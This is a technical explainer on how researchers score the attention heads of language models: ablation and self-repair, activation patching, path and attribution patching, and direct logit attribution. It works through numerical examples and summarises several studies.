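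McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this effect in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top choice, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the layer's direct contribution accounted for 92% of the variation in the size of the response.

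Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads develop because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found that a model trained without dropout still compensated for ablation.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in Pythia-1B across a million tokens of ordinary text, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. Self-repair was common, especially in later layers, and also appeared in other model families. It was almost never complete, but on some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Because self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next, a single correction factor, such as dividing every ablation score by 0.3, won't work.

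They identified two mechanisms. One is the final layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

If the right answer's logit is 15, the head directly contributes 0.5, and ablating it shrinks the normalization scale from $S$ to $S'$ with $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the expected 0.5 loss disappears without any other component responding. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, $S/S'$ exceeded 1 on 91% of tokens when the head's output was replaced by a resampled one, 99% when it was replaced by the mean, and all of them when it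 was replaced by zeros. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. They recommend either holding the normalization scale at its original value or avoiding zero ablation.

The other mechanism is called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. If the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons differ between prompts, so no fixed set could be switched off beforehand.

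On this second account, "repair" is misleading because the neuron was opposing the head all along. Ahmad and colleagues extended the idea to four instruction-tuned models. They found one or two neurons per model that carried more than half of the true-or-false judgement, then changed those neurons' values step by step. Of 81 later neurons and other small directions that could respond, 68 responded approximately in proportion to the change. Most of these (52) were counterweights, which oppose the main neurons on a normal run and oppose them less as their signal weakens. On GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the change could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

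Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. But the experiments differ, because removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, while swapping one neuron's value for its partner's doesn't necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues also studied only one task, and their rule held only between the original value and the partner's value.

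Other evidence also supports the view that later components routinely oppose earlier ones. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, on ordinary text and without ablation. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this effect cannot explain GPT-2's backup heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) distinguishes a drop in opposition from a backup response. As researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one, the opposition from other heads shrank until almost none was left to remove, while the backup heads contributed more and more.

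Because of this, testing heads one at a time can miss an entire branch of a mechanism. Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate head twice, once with the name movers in place and once with them already removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. They scored the rankings by the probability that a known backup head ranks above some other head, where 0.5 is random guessing. Their method scored 0.941, and single ablation scored 0.603. When they first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, instead of the name movers, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups were specific to the name movers. The method requires knowing the main heads in advance.

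### Necessity in context

A large drop after ablation shows that the model needed the head's output on these prompts, given this replacement and with the other components in place. The head may still have contributed if the drop is small, because other components may have hidden the loss by taking over its role or by counteracting it less.

A large drop also doesn't show what the head does. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* ranks claims from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability, an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution and a mechanistic role. Four of the five heads that mattered most for copying in GPT-2 small were in the first two layers, where a head's output can affect nearly everything that follows. Removing such a head could damage copying simply because it damages the model's handling of text in general. The paper therefore claims an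 intervention effect for these heads, but not that they do the copying.

Ye and colleagues needed a different experiment to show what their heads contribute. They gave Gemma-2 a plain prompt whose natural answer was a digit $x$, and added the output that a head had produced on the off-by-one task. One head raised the logit of $x+1$, another lowered the logit of $x-1$, and a third raised the logits of all digits above $x$. The combined effect amounted to adding one only when they added the outputs of nine heads.

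## Restoring heads by activation patching

Unlike ablation, which measures the damage to a working run, activation patching usually starts from a run in which the behaviour is missing and measures how much of it comes back.

### Three runs and a fraction

In the name task, the clean prompt ends with "John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The corrupted prompt ends with "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" correct. The measure on both prompts is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

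1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every head. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is now −1.0.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the saved clean one. The logit difference comes to 0.6.

The restoration score is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that the patch closes:

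$$R_h = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{0.6 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{1.6}{4.0} = 0.40$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect on the logit difference, and a score of 1 means the patch fully restored it. Only the third run changes from one head to the next, so scoring all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 146 runs per prompt pair.

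The researcher also has to choose which token positions to patch. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, patched each head of GPT-2 small only at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. This finds heads that write to that position, but it gives little or no credit to heads that detect the repeated name, because they write their results earlier in the sentence.

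Patching in a head's clean output also restores some of the effect of earlier components, because the head computed that output from a clean residual stream. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompt consists of two random words. Restoring the neuron's clean value fully recovers the answer, for a score of 1. Restoring the head's clean output scores 0 because the neuron's input still lacks "Peace", even though the model cannot complete the phrase without the head. A component with a high score late in a model may therefore be only the last step of a longer computation.

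### Scores below 0, above 1 and over a tiny gap

A valid score can be below 0 or above 1. Suppose that two heads account for the whole gap of 4.0 in the example above. Compared with its corrupted output, one head's clean output adds 5.0 to the logit difference, while the other's subtracts 1.0. Patching the helpful head alone takes the logit difference from −1.0 to 4.0, a score of 1.25. Patching the opposing head alone takes it to −2.0, a score of −0.25. The two scores add up to 1.

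GPT-2 small has heads with positive restoration scores and heads with negative ones. Munigety reports a recovery of +1.02 for head 9 of layer 9, one of the name movers, and +0.96 on reworded prompts. These figures are probably fractions of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, although Munigety does not say so outright. Head 7 of layer 10 had a strongly negative score. Munigety calls it a backup head, but Wang and colleagues had classed it as a negative name mover, which fits the score better.

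The restoration score is also unreliable when its denominator, the clean logit difference minus the corrupted one, is close to zero. If the clean value is 0.05 and the corrupted one is 0.00, a patch that raises the logit difference to 0.10 scores 200% for a change too small to matter. If noise puts the clean value slightly below the corrupted one, every helpful head gets a negative score.

A prompt pair with a very small gap can distort the average score. Suppose a head closes 1.6 of a gap of 4.0 on one prompt pair, and on another pair it lowers the logit difference by 0.2 where the gap is 0.05. The two scores are 0.40 and −4.0, which average −1.8. Dividing the total change by the total gap gives 1.4/4.05, or 0.35, which is a fairer description of the head. When Sun and colleagues report a share of the gap, they average the changes and the gaps before dividing. They also drop any prompt pair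 on which the model's preferred option leads by less than 0.10 in probability in either run, because they found that small numerical differences between GPUs could change the answer when two options were nearly tied.

### A raw score: the persuasion study

Sun and colleagues' main score has no denominator at all. In their study of persuasion, each question has four options, and the clean prompt contains a neutral sentence where the corrupted one argues for a particular wrong option. The rest of the prompt is the same. For each head or MLP layer $c$ they compute

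$$R(c) = \mathbb{E}_i\left[p_{\text{correct}}(\text{persuasive prompt } i,\ c \text{ patched}) - p_{\text{correct}}(\text{persuasive prompt } i)\right]$$

The restoration score is the average rise in the right option's probability when a component's clean output is restored. The average covers only the prompt pairs on which the argument had worked. There were 277 such pairs from 64 questions for Llama-3 8B, and 142 pairs from 40 questions for Gemma-3 12B.

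They scored every head in four models, which have between 768 and 1,152 heads each. In a later experiment they replaced the name of the wrong answer in the passage with a description ("Herodotus" became "the Father of History") to check that the heads were not just copying a name. They also reported the share of the gap for that experiment.

| Model | Strongest head | Gain in probability (points) | Next-best head | Gain without the name | Share of the gap without the name |
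|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | layer 17, head 24 | 47.3 | 12.0 | 55.4 | 67% |
| Gemma-3 12B | layer 29, head 11 | 65.7 | 12.5 | 71.7 | 73% |
| OLMo-2 7B | layer 18, head 19 | 36.4 | 11.4 | 39.2 | 57% |
| Qwen-3 4B | layer 24, head 31 | 36.1 | 28.4 | 34.2 | 35% |

In the first three models, a single head scored far above the rest, but Qwen-3 had four heads above 15 points. On a second task, in which a web page contained an instruction to select that page as the best source, Qwen-3's ten strongest heads ranged only from 14.4 down to 7.7 points. Gemma-3's strongest head also changed on that task, to head 6 of layer 28.

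The last two columns show how normalizing changes the comparison. Without the name, the strongest heads of OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 had similar raw scores, 39.2 and 34.2 points. But the clean and corrupted runs were about 69 points apart in OLMo-2 and about 97 in Qwen-3, so OLMo-2's head closed 57% of the gap and Qwen-3's closed 35%. The raw score measures how much the answer changed, and it doesn't become extreme when the gap is small. The normalized score is better for comparing models or prompt sets whose gaps differ.

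A raw score measured in probability can also hide large differences in logits. Patching the strongest heads of OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 raised the right answer's probability by almost the same number of points on the original passages, but its logit rose by 1.7 in OLMo-2 and by 8.3 in Qwen-3. Sun and colleagues also tested patching without persuasion, on questions that the model could answer only after reading extra evidence. Patching head 29 of layer 24 in Qwen-3 raised the right answer's logit relative to "cannot be determined" by 11.3, from −22.8 to −11.5. The right answer's probability rose by only 6.3 points, because its logit was still well below that of "cannot be determined".

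The same test limits what we can conclude about head 24 of layer 17 in Llama-3. It was again the strongest head, and patching it changed the model's answer to the right one on 44.6% of 500 questions. This evidence suggests that the head is used to choose among options, whether the reason for the choice is good or bad, and that persuasion works through it.

Patching parts of a head narrows down what it carries. When Sun and colleagues copied only the clean attention pattern of head 24 and left the content it read unchanged, they recovered 42.1 of the 47.3 points. The passage therefore works mostly by changing which option the head attends to. The head's output varies mainly along three directions, which separate the four options. Patching its output along those three directions raised the probability by 50.4 points, and patching the rest of its output lowered it by 0.4 points.

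Their appendices do include random controls, but for other measurements. They compared the geometry of the selected heads' outputs with that of 16 randomly sampled heads per model, whose outputs grouped much less clearly by answer option. They steered the heads' attention along random directions, which left the choice of option at chance. Training a small correction on Llama-3's head 24 raised accuracy under persuasion from 53.7% to 75.1%, while the same training on a random head in that layer reached 54.2%.

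They report no random-head control for the restoration score itself. This matters little for single heads, because they scored every head in the model, and Llama-3's tenth-best head gained only 4.0 points. They chose and scored the heads on the same prompts, but the top head's lead of 35 points over the next-best of 1,024 heads is unlikely to be luck. The missing control matters more where they patch several heads at once, because we can't tell from single-head scores what a random group would restore.

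### Patching in the other direction

The reverse experiment copies a head's corrupted output into the clean run. It is the counterfactual ablation of the previous section, and its natural score is the share of the gap that it destroys:

$$D_h = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $m_{\text{patched}}$ comes from the clean run with the head's output replaced by its corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this direction noising and the usual one denoising. If the measure were a sum of the heads' contributions, the two scores would be equal. They differ when one head's effect depends on another's output.

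Suppose heads A and B both feed a later component that produces the answer. In an AND arrangement the answer needs both heads, and in an OR arrangement either one is enough. In the clean run both heads carry the right signal, and in the corrupted run neither does. The table shows the results of patching head A alone. Patching head B alone gives the same results.

| Arrangement | Clean output of A into the corrupted run | Corrupted output of A into the clean run |
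|---|---|---|
| AND: the answer needs A and B | B is still corrupted, so nothing returns: $R = 0$ | The answer fails: $D = 1$ |
| OR: the answer needs A or B | The answer returns: $R = 1$ | B still supplies the signal, so nothing is lost: $D = 0$ |

Restoring heads one at a time misses both heads of the AND, where the behaviour needs both, and corrupting them one at a time misses both heads of the OR, where either is enough. In each case the researcher would find the later component that combines the heads' outputs and conclude that nothing feeds into it.

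Both arrangements occur in real models. The "Nobel Peace" example is an AND, because the neuron needs both the copied word and the word at its own position. Backup heads make an OR, because the name movers and their backups can each supply the name. In an informal experiment that a data scientist posted to a forum in 2026, a small Qwen model had to name the missing item in a list of four fruits. Restoring the attention output of layer 12 recovered 79.9% of the gap, so the layer could supply the answer by itself. The model did not depend on that layer, though, since zeroing the same output in the clean run left 92.6% of the logit difference in place.

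Sun and colleagues tested the same heads in both directions. After locating the heads that select an answer option, they looked for earlier heads that read the misleading passage. They made a second version of each passage by replacing the wrong answer's name with a generic phrase, such as "a person" for "Christopher Columbus", and kept the cases in which the model then answered correctly. They selected eight earlier heads in each model and patched them together at the answer-option tokens.

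In Gemma-3, copying the heads' outputs from the anonymous version into the persuasive run restored 63% of the gap in the right answer's probability, while copying the persuasive outputs into the anonymous run destroyed only 12%. The logits showed the same imbalance, with shifts of 11.9 and 4.5, so the flattening of probability near 0 and 1 cannot explain all of it. Persuasion in Gemma-3 seems to need both these heads and something else, so removing their signal has a much larger effect than adding it alone. Llama-3 showed the opposite pattern, with 46% restored and 72% destroyed. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on which direction a study reports.

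Heimersheim and Nanda describe a successful restoration as evidence that the patched output is sufficient, and a successful disruption as evidence that it is necessary. Both properties depend on the prompts and on the state of the other components.

### Single-head scores do not add up

The AND arrangement also means that heads can restore more together than the sum of their separate scores. In the forum experiment, the logit difference was 9.35 on the clean prompt and −10.72 on the corrupted one. Head 4 and head 9 of layer 12 each restored 17.2% of that gap when patched alone, which moved the logit difference to about −7.3 and left the wrong fruit well ahead. Together they restored 74.8%, which moved it to about +4.3, so the model named the right fruit.

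Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so the experimenter's suggestion that one head's output becomes the other's input cannot be right. A later layer must respond more than proportionally to the two outputs together. The result comes from a single pair of prompts, so it illustrates the problem but is little evidence of how common it is.

Some apparent cooperation between heads comes from scoring them by probability. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, the right one is 4 logits behind, and two heads each add exactly 2 logits. The right answer starts at a probability of 1.8%. Either head alone raises it to 11.9%, a gain of 10 points, and both raise it to 50%, a gain of 48. The joint gain in probability is more than twice the sum of the single gains, even though the heads contribute independently to the logit. This may explain part of what Sun and colleagues found in Qwen-3, where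 two heads gained 28.0 and 36.0 points separately and 79.7 together. This effect cannot explain the forum result, which used the logit difference.

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, patched growing sets of heads while studying a failure of prompts with worked examples. Each prompt shows Pythia-1B eight labelled descriptions of animals and then a new description to label. When the new description fits a dog, the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.443 if the eight labels are balanced, but only 0.048 if all eight are "cat". Liu copied head outputs from the balanced prompt into the all-"cat" prompt and computed the normalized score, adding heads in order of their individual scores.

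| Heads patched together | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|
| 1 (layer 10, head 5) | 16.7% |
| 2 | 39.1% |
| 4 | 87.6% |
| 8 | 129.8% |

No head scored more than 16.7% alone, so the individual scores of the best four add up to at most 66.8%, but together those heads restored 87.6%. With eight heads restored, the model gave "dog" a higher probability than it did on the balanced prompt. Liu's measure is also a probability, so the curve in the previous example probably accounts for some of the surplus over the summed scores.

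Liu also tried removing heads by setting them to zero. This did not bring "dog" back in the all-"cat" prompt, and it lowered accuracy on balanced prompts. The paper is inconsistent about which heads were removed. According to its results section, they were the two that DLA had ranked highest, head 5 of layer 10 and head 2 of layer 11, and only the first of these is among the four heads that restored 87.6%. According to its discussion section, they were those four heads, so the test may not have covered the whole set.

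The two results would be compatible even if it did. Patching inserts outputs that the heads computed from balanced examples, and these can add support for "dog". Zeroing only removes the heads' support for "cat", and Liu argues that other heads still support "cat". Patching the four heads can therefore be enough to reverse the behaviour even if they are not its only source.

Interpreting a joint score also requires knowing how much an arbitrary set of the same size would restore. Liu found that restoring the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 recovered 98.4% of the gap (95% confidence interval 84% to 112%), then tested all 560 possible sets of three layers. The chosen set ranked second, the average set recovered 18.0%, and 1.4% of sets recovered more than 80%. An exhaustive test is impractical for heads, because Pythia-1B's 128 heads form more than ten million sets of four.

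The usual compromise is to pick the heads that score best individually and then test them together. This misses pairs of heads when the behaviour strictly requires both, because restoring either one alone scores 0. Also patching corrupted activations into the clean run finds these heads, since corrupting either one breaks the behaviour.

### Following a single path

Ordinary patching lets a change flow into every later component, so a score does not show how the head's output reached the answer. Path patching lets the change reach only one chosen component. To test whether head A affects the answer through head B, a researcher runs the corrupted prompt with A's clean output in place and holds everything between A and B at its corrupted values. The researcher records B's output and then inserts only that output into a new corrupted run.

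Heimersheim and Nanda explain that path patching can distinguish whether head A affects the answer only through head B, or affects it directly while B reads A's output and strengthens or cancels it. Ordinary patching gives both heads high scores in either case. Path patching shows whether A still matters when the route through B is blocked.

Liu used path patching on the two heads that DLA ranked highest and found that only 1.6% of the effect passed from one to the other, so they appear to work in parallel. In a similar test, Sun and colleagues patched the earlier attention layers, which include the heads that read the misleading passage, while holding the attention patterns of the option-choosing heads fixed. Most of the effect on the answer disappeared. When they copied only the altered attention patterns into a fresh run, much of the effect returned.

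GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, and each pair has more than one path to test, because the later head can use the earlier head's output to decide where to attend or what to copy. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise starting with coarse patches, such as the whole residual stream at one position, and testing individual paths last.

### A gradient in place of thousands of runs

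Even single-head patching takes a lot of compute in a large model when a researcher wants a score at every token position. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so a 100-token prompt requires 120,000 patched runs. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023) proposed a way to estimate all these scores together with two forward passes and one backward pass, which he said takes about 30,000 times less compute.

The backward pass computes a gradient, which states how fast the measure would change for a tiny change in each number of a head's output. The estimate multiplies this rate by the change that the patch would make:

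$$\hat{\Delta}_h = \left(a_h^{\text{clean}} - a_h^{\text{corrupted}}\right) \cdot \nabla_{a_h} m$$

Here $a_h$ is the head's output, $m$ is the measure, and the gradient $\nabla_{a_h} m$ comes from the corrupted run. Dividing $\hat{\Delta}_h$ by the gap in $m$ between the clean and corrupted runs gives an estimated restoration score. DLA has a similar form, with the answer direction in place of the gradient. Unlike DLA, attribution patching includes the effects of later layers, which it assumes respond linearly.

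That assumption fails when the patch is large or a later layer is close to a threshold. Suppose a later head puts 99.9% of its attention on the wrong name. A tiny push hardly changes this, so the gradient through that head is almost zero, but the full patch may still be large enough to shift its attention to the right name. Nanda found the estimate decent for small pieces such as head outputs and poor for the whole residual stream. The estimate also misses joint effects between heads in the same layer, because their separate estimates add up by construction. For the fruit task, the estimate for heads 4 and 9 together would be exactly the sum of their separate estimates.

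Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how far the estimates stray from real patching in five model families. They write the true effect as the estimate plus a correction for curvature and a smaller remainder:

$$\Delta_h = \nabla_{a_h} m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

The vector $\delta$ is the change in the head's output, and $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the gradient changes along the way. Zhang and Wang found that nearly all of the curvature arises in the layers after the patched component, whereas earlier corrections had targeted curvature in the component itself. In three models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04).

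For the five components with the largest true effects on each task, the average error was 18% of the range of true effects on the name task in GPT-2 small and 20% in Llama-3.1-8B. On factual recall, it was between 42% and 69% in every model tested. Adding the curvature term in five small steps reduced the name-task errors to 3% and 4%, but Llama-3.1-8B's error on factual recall only fell from 53% to 49%. The factual prompts were corrupted with a random word in the third position, a harsher change than a matched swap, so the errors may be smaller on better-matched pairs.

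The ranking can stay mostly accurate despite errors of this size. On the name task, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads that real patching ranked highest. It missed head 11 of layer 4, which belongs to the known circuit. Real patching ranked this head 7th, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The curvature correction raised it to 12th.

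Zhang and Wang propose computing the size of the curvature term relative to the estimate and correcting only the heads where it is large. Head 11 of layer 4 scored 1.32 on this test, far above their threshold of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, the test flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged were that far off. By their count, the correction takes at least two backward passes per head, while patching a head directly takes one forward pass, so for heads exact patching seems simpler. They mention a newer method, Guided-AP, that learns the estimates' typical errors from a few exact measurements and adjusts the remaining estimates.

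Nanda presents the shortcut as a way to find candidate heads, the best of which are then tested with real patching. Missing an important head is worse than including an unimportant one at this stage, so the shortlist should be longer than the expected circuit. On the name task, extending the shortlist from 20 heads to 30 would have added head 11 of layer 4 and required ten more runs per prompt pair.

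## Ranking heads by residual movement or by direct logit attribution

Patching every head of GPT-2 small is practical, but Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 heads, and patching each of them on 200 prompt pairs would take more than a million runs. Researchers therefore often shortlist heads first, using attribution patching or simpler scores that need only each head's output from an ordinary run. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) estimate that patching every head takes roughly a hundred times as much compute as their one-run score.

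Some scores measure how far a head moves the residual stream in any direction, while direct logit attribution (DLA) measures how far it moves the stream towards the answer, so the two can rank the same heads in opposite orders.

### Measures of movement

The simplest measure is the L2 norm of a head's output, $\|a_h\|$. *CircuitLens* (2026), a method for choosing training problems for reasoning models, scores each problem by taking the largest output norm of each chosen reasoning head over all tokens, then averaging across heads. The paper's stated reason is that norms "directly measure how much information a head contributes to the residual stream". But a head that adds the same large vector on every prompt also scores highly, even though its output carries no information about the problem. The raw score also correlated with problem length (0.568), presumably because a longer text gives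 the maximum more chances to be large. Correcting for problem length reduced the correlation to 0.013.

Researchers can remove the constant part by measuring the change between the clean and corrupted runs, $\|a_h^{\text{clean}} - a_h^{\text{corrupted}}\|$.

Cosine similarity measures how far the direction of the residual stream has turned, for example from $r$ before a patch to $r'$ after it:

$$\cos(r, r') = \frac{r \cdot r'}{\|r\|\,\|r'\|}$$

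The value is 1 when the two streams point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. Researchers may also compare the stream with a reference direction, such as one that separates misaligned answers from ordinary ones.

The logit lens is an intermediate readout that expresses residual movement as words. The researcher multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers, and checks how far a particular word has risen in the ranking. Later versions first apply a linear map that approximates the remaining layers. A shift in the readout has a direction, but it is towards a word the researcher expects to find inside the model, which need not be the answer.

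### The DLA formula and the final normalization

Let $a_h$ be a head's output at the last token position and let $d$ be the answer direction. Then

$$\text{DLA}_h = \frac{a_h \cdot d}{S}, \qquad d = u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $S$ is the scale by which the final normalization divides the residual stream in that run. If $a_h \cdot d$ is 10 and $S$ is 20, the head adds 0.5 to the logit difference. To compare two runs, researchers put the change in the head's output in place of $a_h$. Some models also subtract the vector's mean or multiply each number by a learned weight before the unembedding, and the same steps then apply to $a_h$.

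Because these contributions add up to the logit difference, apart from any constant bias, researchers can also check whether heads are the right components to study. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) does this for 50 transformers trained to tell whether an elliptic curve has rank 0 or 1. One MLP layer contributed on average 7.5 times as much as an individual head, and the heads together accounted for less than 15% of the variance in the output.

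DLA also needs no second prompt. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* reports that patching produced false positives because it removed the conflict under study. The paper therefore located its heads by logit attribution, which measures what each head contributes while the conflict is still present.

Studies differ in how they treat the final normalization. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out, and so do Gema and colleagues. Dividing all scores by the same $S$ doesn't change the heads' order on a single prompt, but it matters when scores are averaged over prompts. A head output with $a_h \cdot d = 10$ adds 0.5 to the logit difference on a prompt where $S$ is 20 and 0.25 on one where $S$ is 40. Without $S$, it scores 10 on both.

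Dividing by $S$ also has a weakness, because it treats the scale as fixed although every head helps to determine it. Suppose the final residual stream is (3, 4), the answer direction is (1, 0), and the normalization divides by the stream's length, 5. The logit difference is 3/5 = 0.6. If one head supplied (0.3, 0.4) of that stream, removing that head would leave (2.7, 3.6), which has length 4.5, and the logit difference would still be 2.7/4.5 = 0.6. DLA nevertheless gives the head a score of 0.3/5 = 0.06.

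*READ* (2026), a method for explaining the output of a video classifier, replaces the fixed direction with the gradient of the normalized logit. This gradient has no component along the residual stream, so an output that only rescales the stream gets no score. The omitted part made up 32 to 44% of the fixed direction in the model studied. A gradient is accurate only for small changes, but the median layer block shifted the stream by 23.8% of its length, and the first block by 97%. READ therefore averages the gradient over the course of each block's contribution. The correction may be smaller or larger in a language model.

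A head's score can use either the answer direction or the unembedding vector of the right token alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) uses a difference, so a head that raises every name equally scores zero. Gema and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues use a single token, but each compares contributions from different parts of the prompt, which removes some of this shared effect.

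### Two heads in three dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and the answer direction is (1, 0, 0). In the corrupted run the final stream is (−0.6, 0, 10), so, ignoring normalization, the logit difference is −0.6 and the wrong answer has the higher logit. Restoring head A's clean output changes the stream by (0.1, 5, 0), restoring head B's changes it by (1.2, 0.5, 0), and restoring head C's changes it by (−1.2, 0.5, 0).

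| Head | Change in the stream | Length of the change | Cosine similarity to the unpatched stream | DLA of the change | Logit difference after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 5, 0) | 5.0 | 0.895 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| B | (1.2, 0.5, 0) | 1.3 | 0.992 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| C | (−1.2, 0.5, 0) | 1.3 | 0.992 | −1.2 | −1.8 |

Head A moves the residual stream almost four times as far as head B and rotates it much more, so both movement scores rank head A first. DLA ranks head B first, and only head B's patch makes the model prefer the right answer. Heads B and C have the same movement scores, although B corrects the answer and C makes it worse.

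The relation between the scores is exact. If $\delta$ is the change in a head's output and $\theta$ is the angle between $\delta$ and the answer direction, then

$$\delta \cdot d = \|\delta\|\,\|d\|\cos\theta$$

Movement depends on $\|\delta\|$ but leaves out $\cos\theta$, which contains both the sign and the relevance to the answer. In the example, $\cos\theta$ is 0.02 for head A and 0.92 for head B. A head that has nothing to do with the question should have a small value like head A's. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per token, and two unrelated directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/64, positive or negative.

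The example has no later layers. In a real model, a later head might read the second dimension, so head A's large movement could change the answer. DLA would miss that effect too.

### What a small movement score can show

The formula also implies that the direct contribution $\delta \cdot d$ can never exceed $\|\delta\|\,\|d\|$, so a head whose output is close to zero cannot directly contribute much to any answer. A small output norm is therefore stronger evidence against a large direct contribution than a large norm is for one.

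Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *SinkRouter*, used this to speed up models on long texts. Attention weights have to sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to read must still attend to something. In the models they studied, such heads often attend to the first token, and the vector they read from it is almost zero. If a head gives the first token a share $p$ of its attention, its output obeys

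$$\|a_h\| \le p\,\|v_{\text{first}}\| + (1-p)\,V_{\max}$$

where $v_{\text{first}}$ is the vector the head takes from the first token and $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest vector it could take from any other. Liu and colleagues regard a head as idle when $p$ exceeds 0.65. The inequality by itself still permits an output 35% as long as $V_{\max}$. In practice the remaining attention is spread thinly. When the first token received about 60% of a head's attention in Llama-3.1-8B, the most that any other token received was about 4%.

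Skipping about 60% of the heads at each generated token, with zeros in place of their outputs, lowered the average score on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, from 50.58 to 49.89 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 54.64 to 54.56 in Llama-3.1-70B. Yi-9B-200K lost more, 1.35 points on average, and fell from 59.5 to 50.5 on one task. Most of the skipped heads were dispensable when they were skipped, but a head with a small direct contribution can still affect the output through later layers.

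### Movement against the model's answer

Most of the evidence that movement misleads in real models is indirect. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) measured movement inside a model, as a shift in an intermediate readout, and compared it with the effect on the answer. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured the movement of the model's final output, which shows what is lost without the sign. Other studies have compared DLA, attention patterns and resemblance to brain activity, but none also ranked the same heads by the length of their change.

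Mazaheri's prompts contain a table that assigns a letter to each of four languages, followed by a short passage in one of them. The model has to give the letter for that language. If the passage is in Japanese and the table pairs Japanese with K and Swedish with V, the right answer is K. Mazaheri then copied activations into this run from a run on a passage in another language, such as Swedish. If the patch carries the idea of Swedish, the model should answer V, the letter for Swedish in its own table. The experiments used Qwen3.6-27B and a readout called the Jacobian lens, which approximates the later layers by an average linear map and shows how highly the word "Swedish" ranks among the model's 248,320 tokens.

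Patching the attention output of layer 39 raised the other language's rank in the readout by 0.133 on a scale from 0 to 1, 4.9 times the shift in the passage's own language. But the model switched to the predicted letter in only 1 of 80 cases. Patching the whole residual stream at the same layer, with the same prompts and token positions, produced the switch in 29 of 80 cases, and patching only head 15 of that layer never did.

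A count of changed answers could miss a smaller effect, so Mazaheri also measured how much each patch raised the predicted letter relative to the other wrong letters. The attention patch's effect was about a seventh as large as the residual stream's. The three patches shifted the readout by 1.83, 1.68 and 1.63 on a logarithmic scale of the word's rank, all within 12% of one another, but their effects on the letter differed by a factor of 7.4. Within each type of patch, the size of the readout shift correlated only weakly with the effect on the answer across cases (0.27, 0.18 and 0.08).

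Patching the whole stream had a larger effect than patching one attention output, as expected, since the stream also contains everything that earlier layers added. But the readout shifted by nearly the same amount for all three patches, so a researcher who ranked them by readout shift would have concluded that they mattered about equally.

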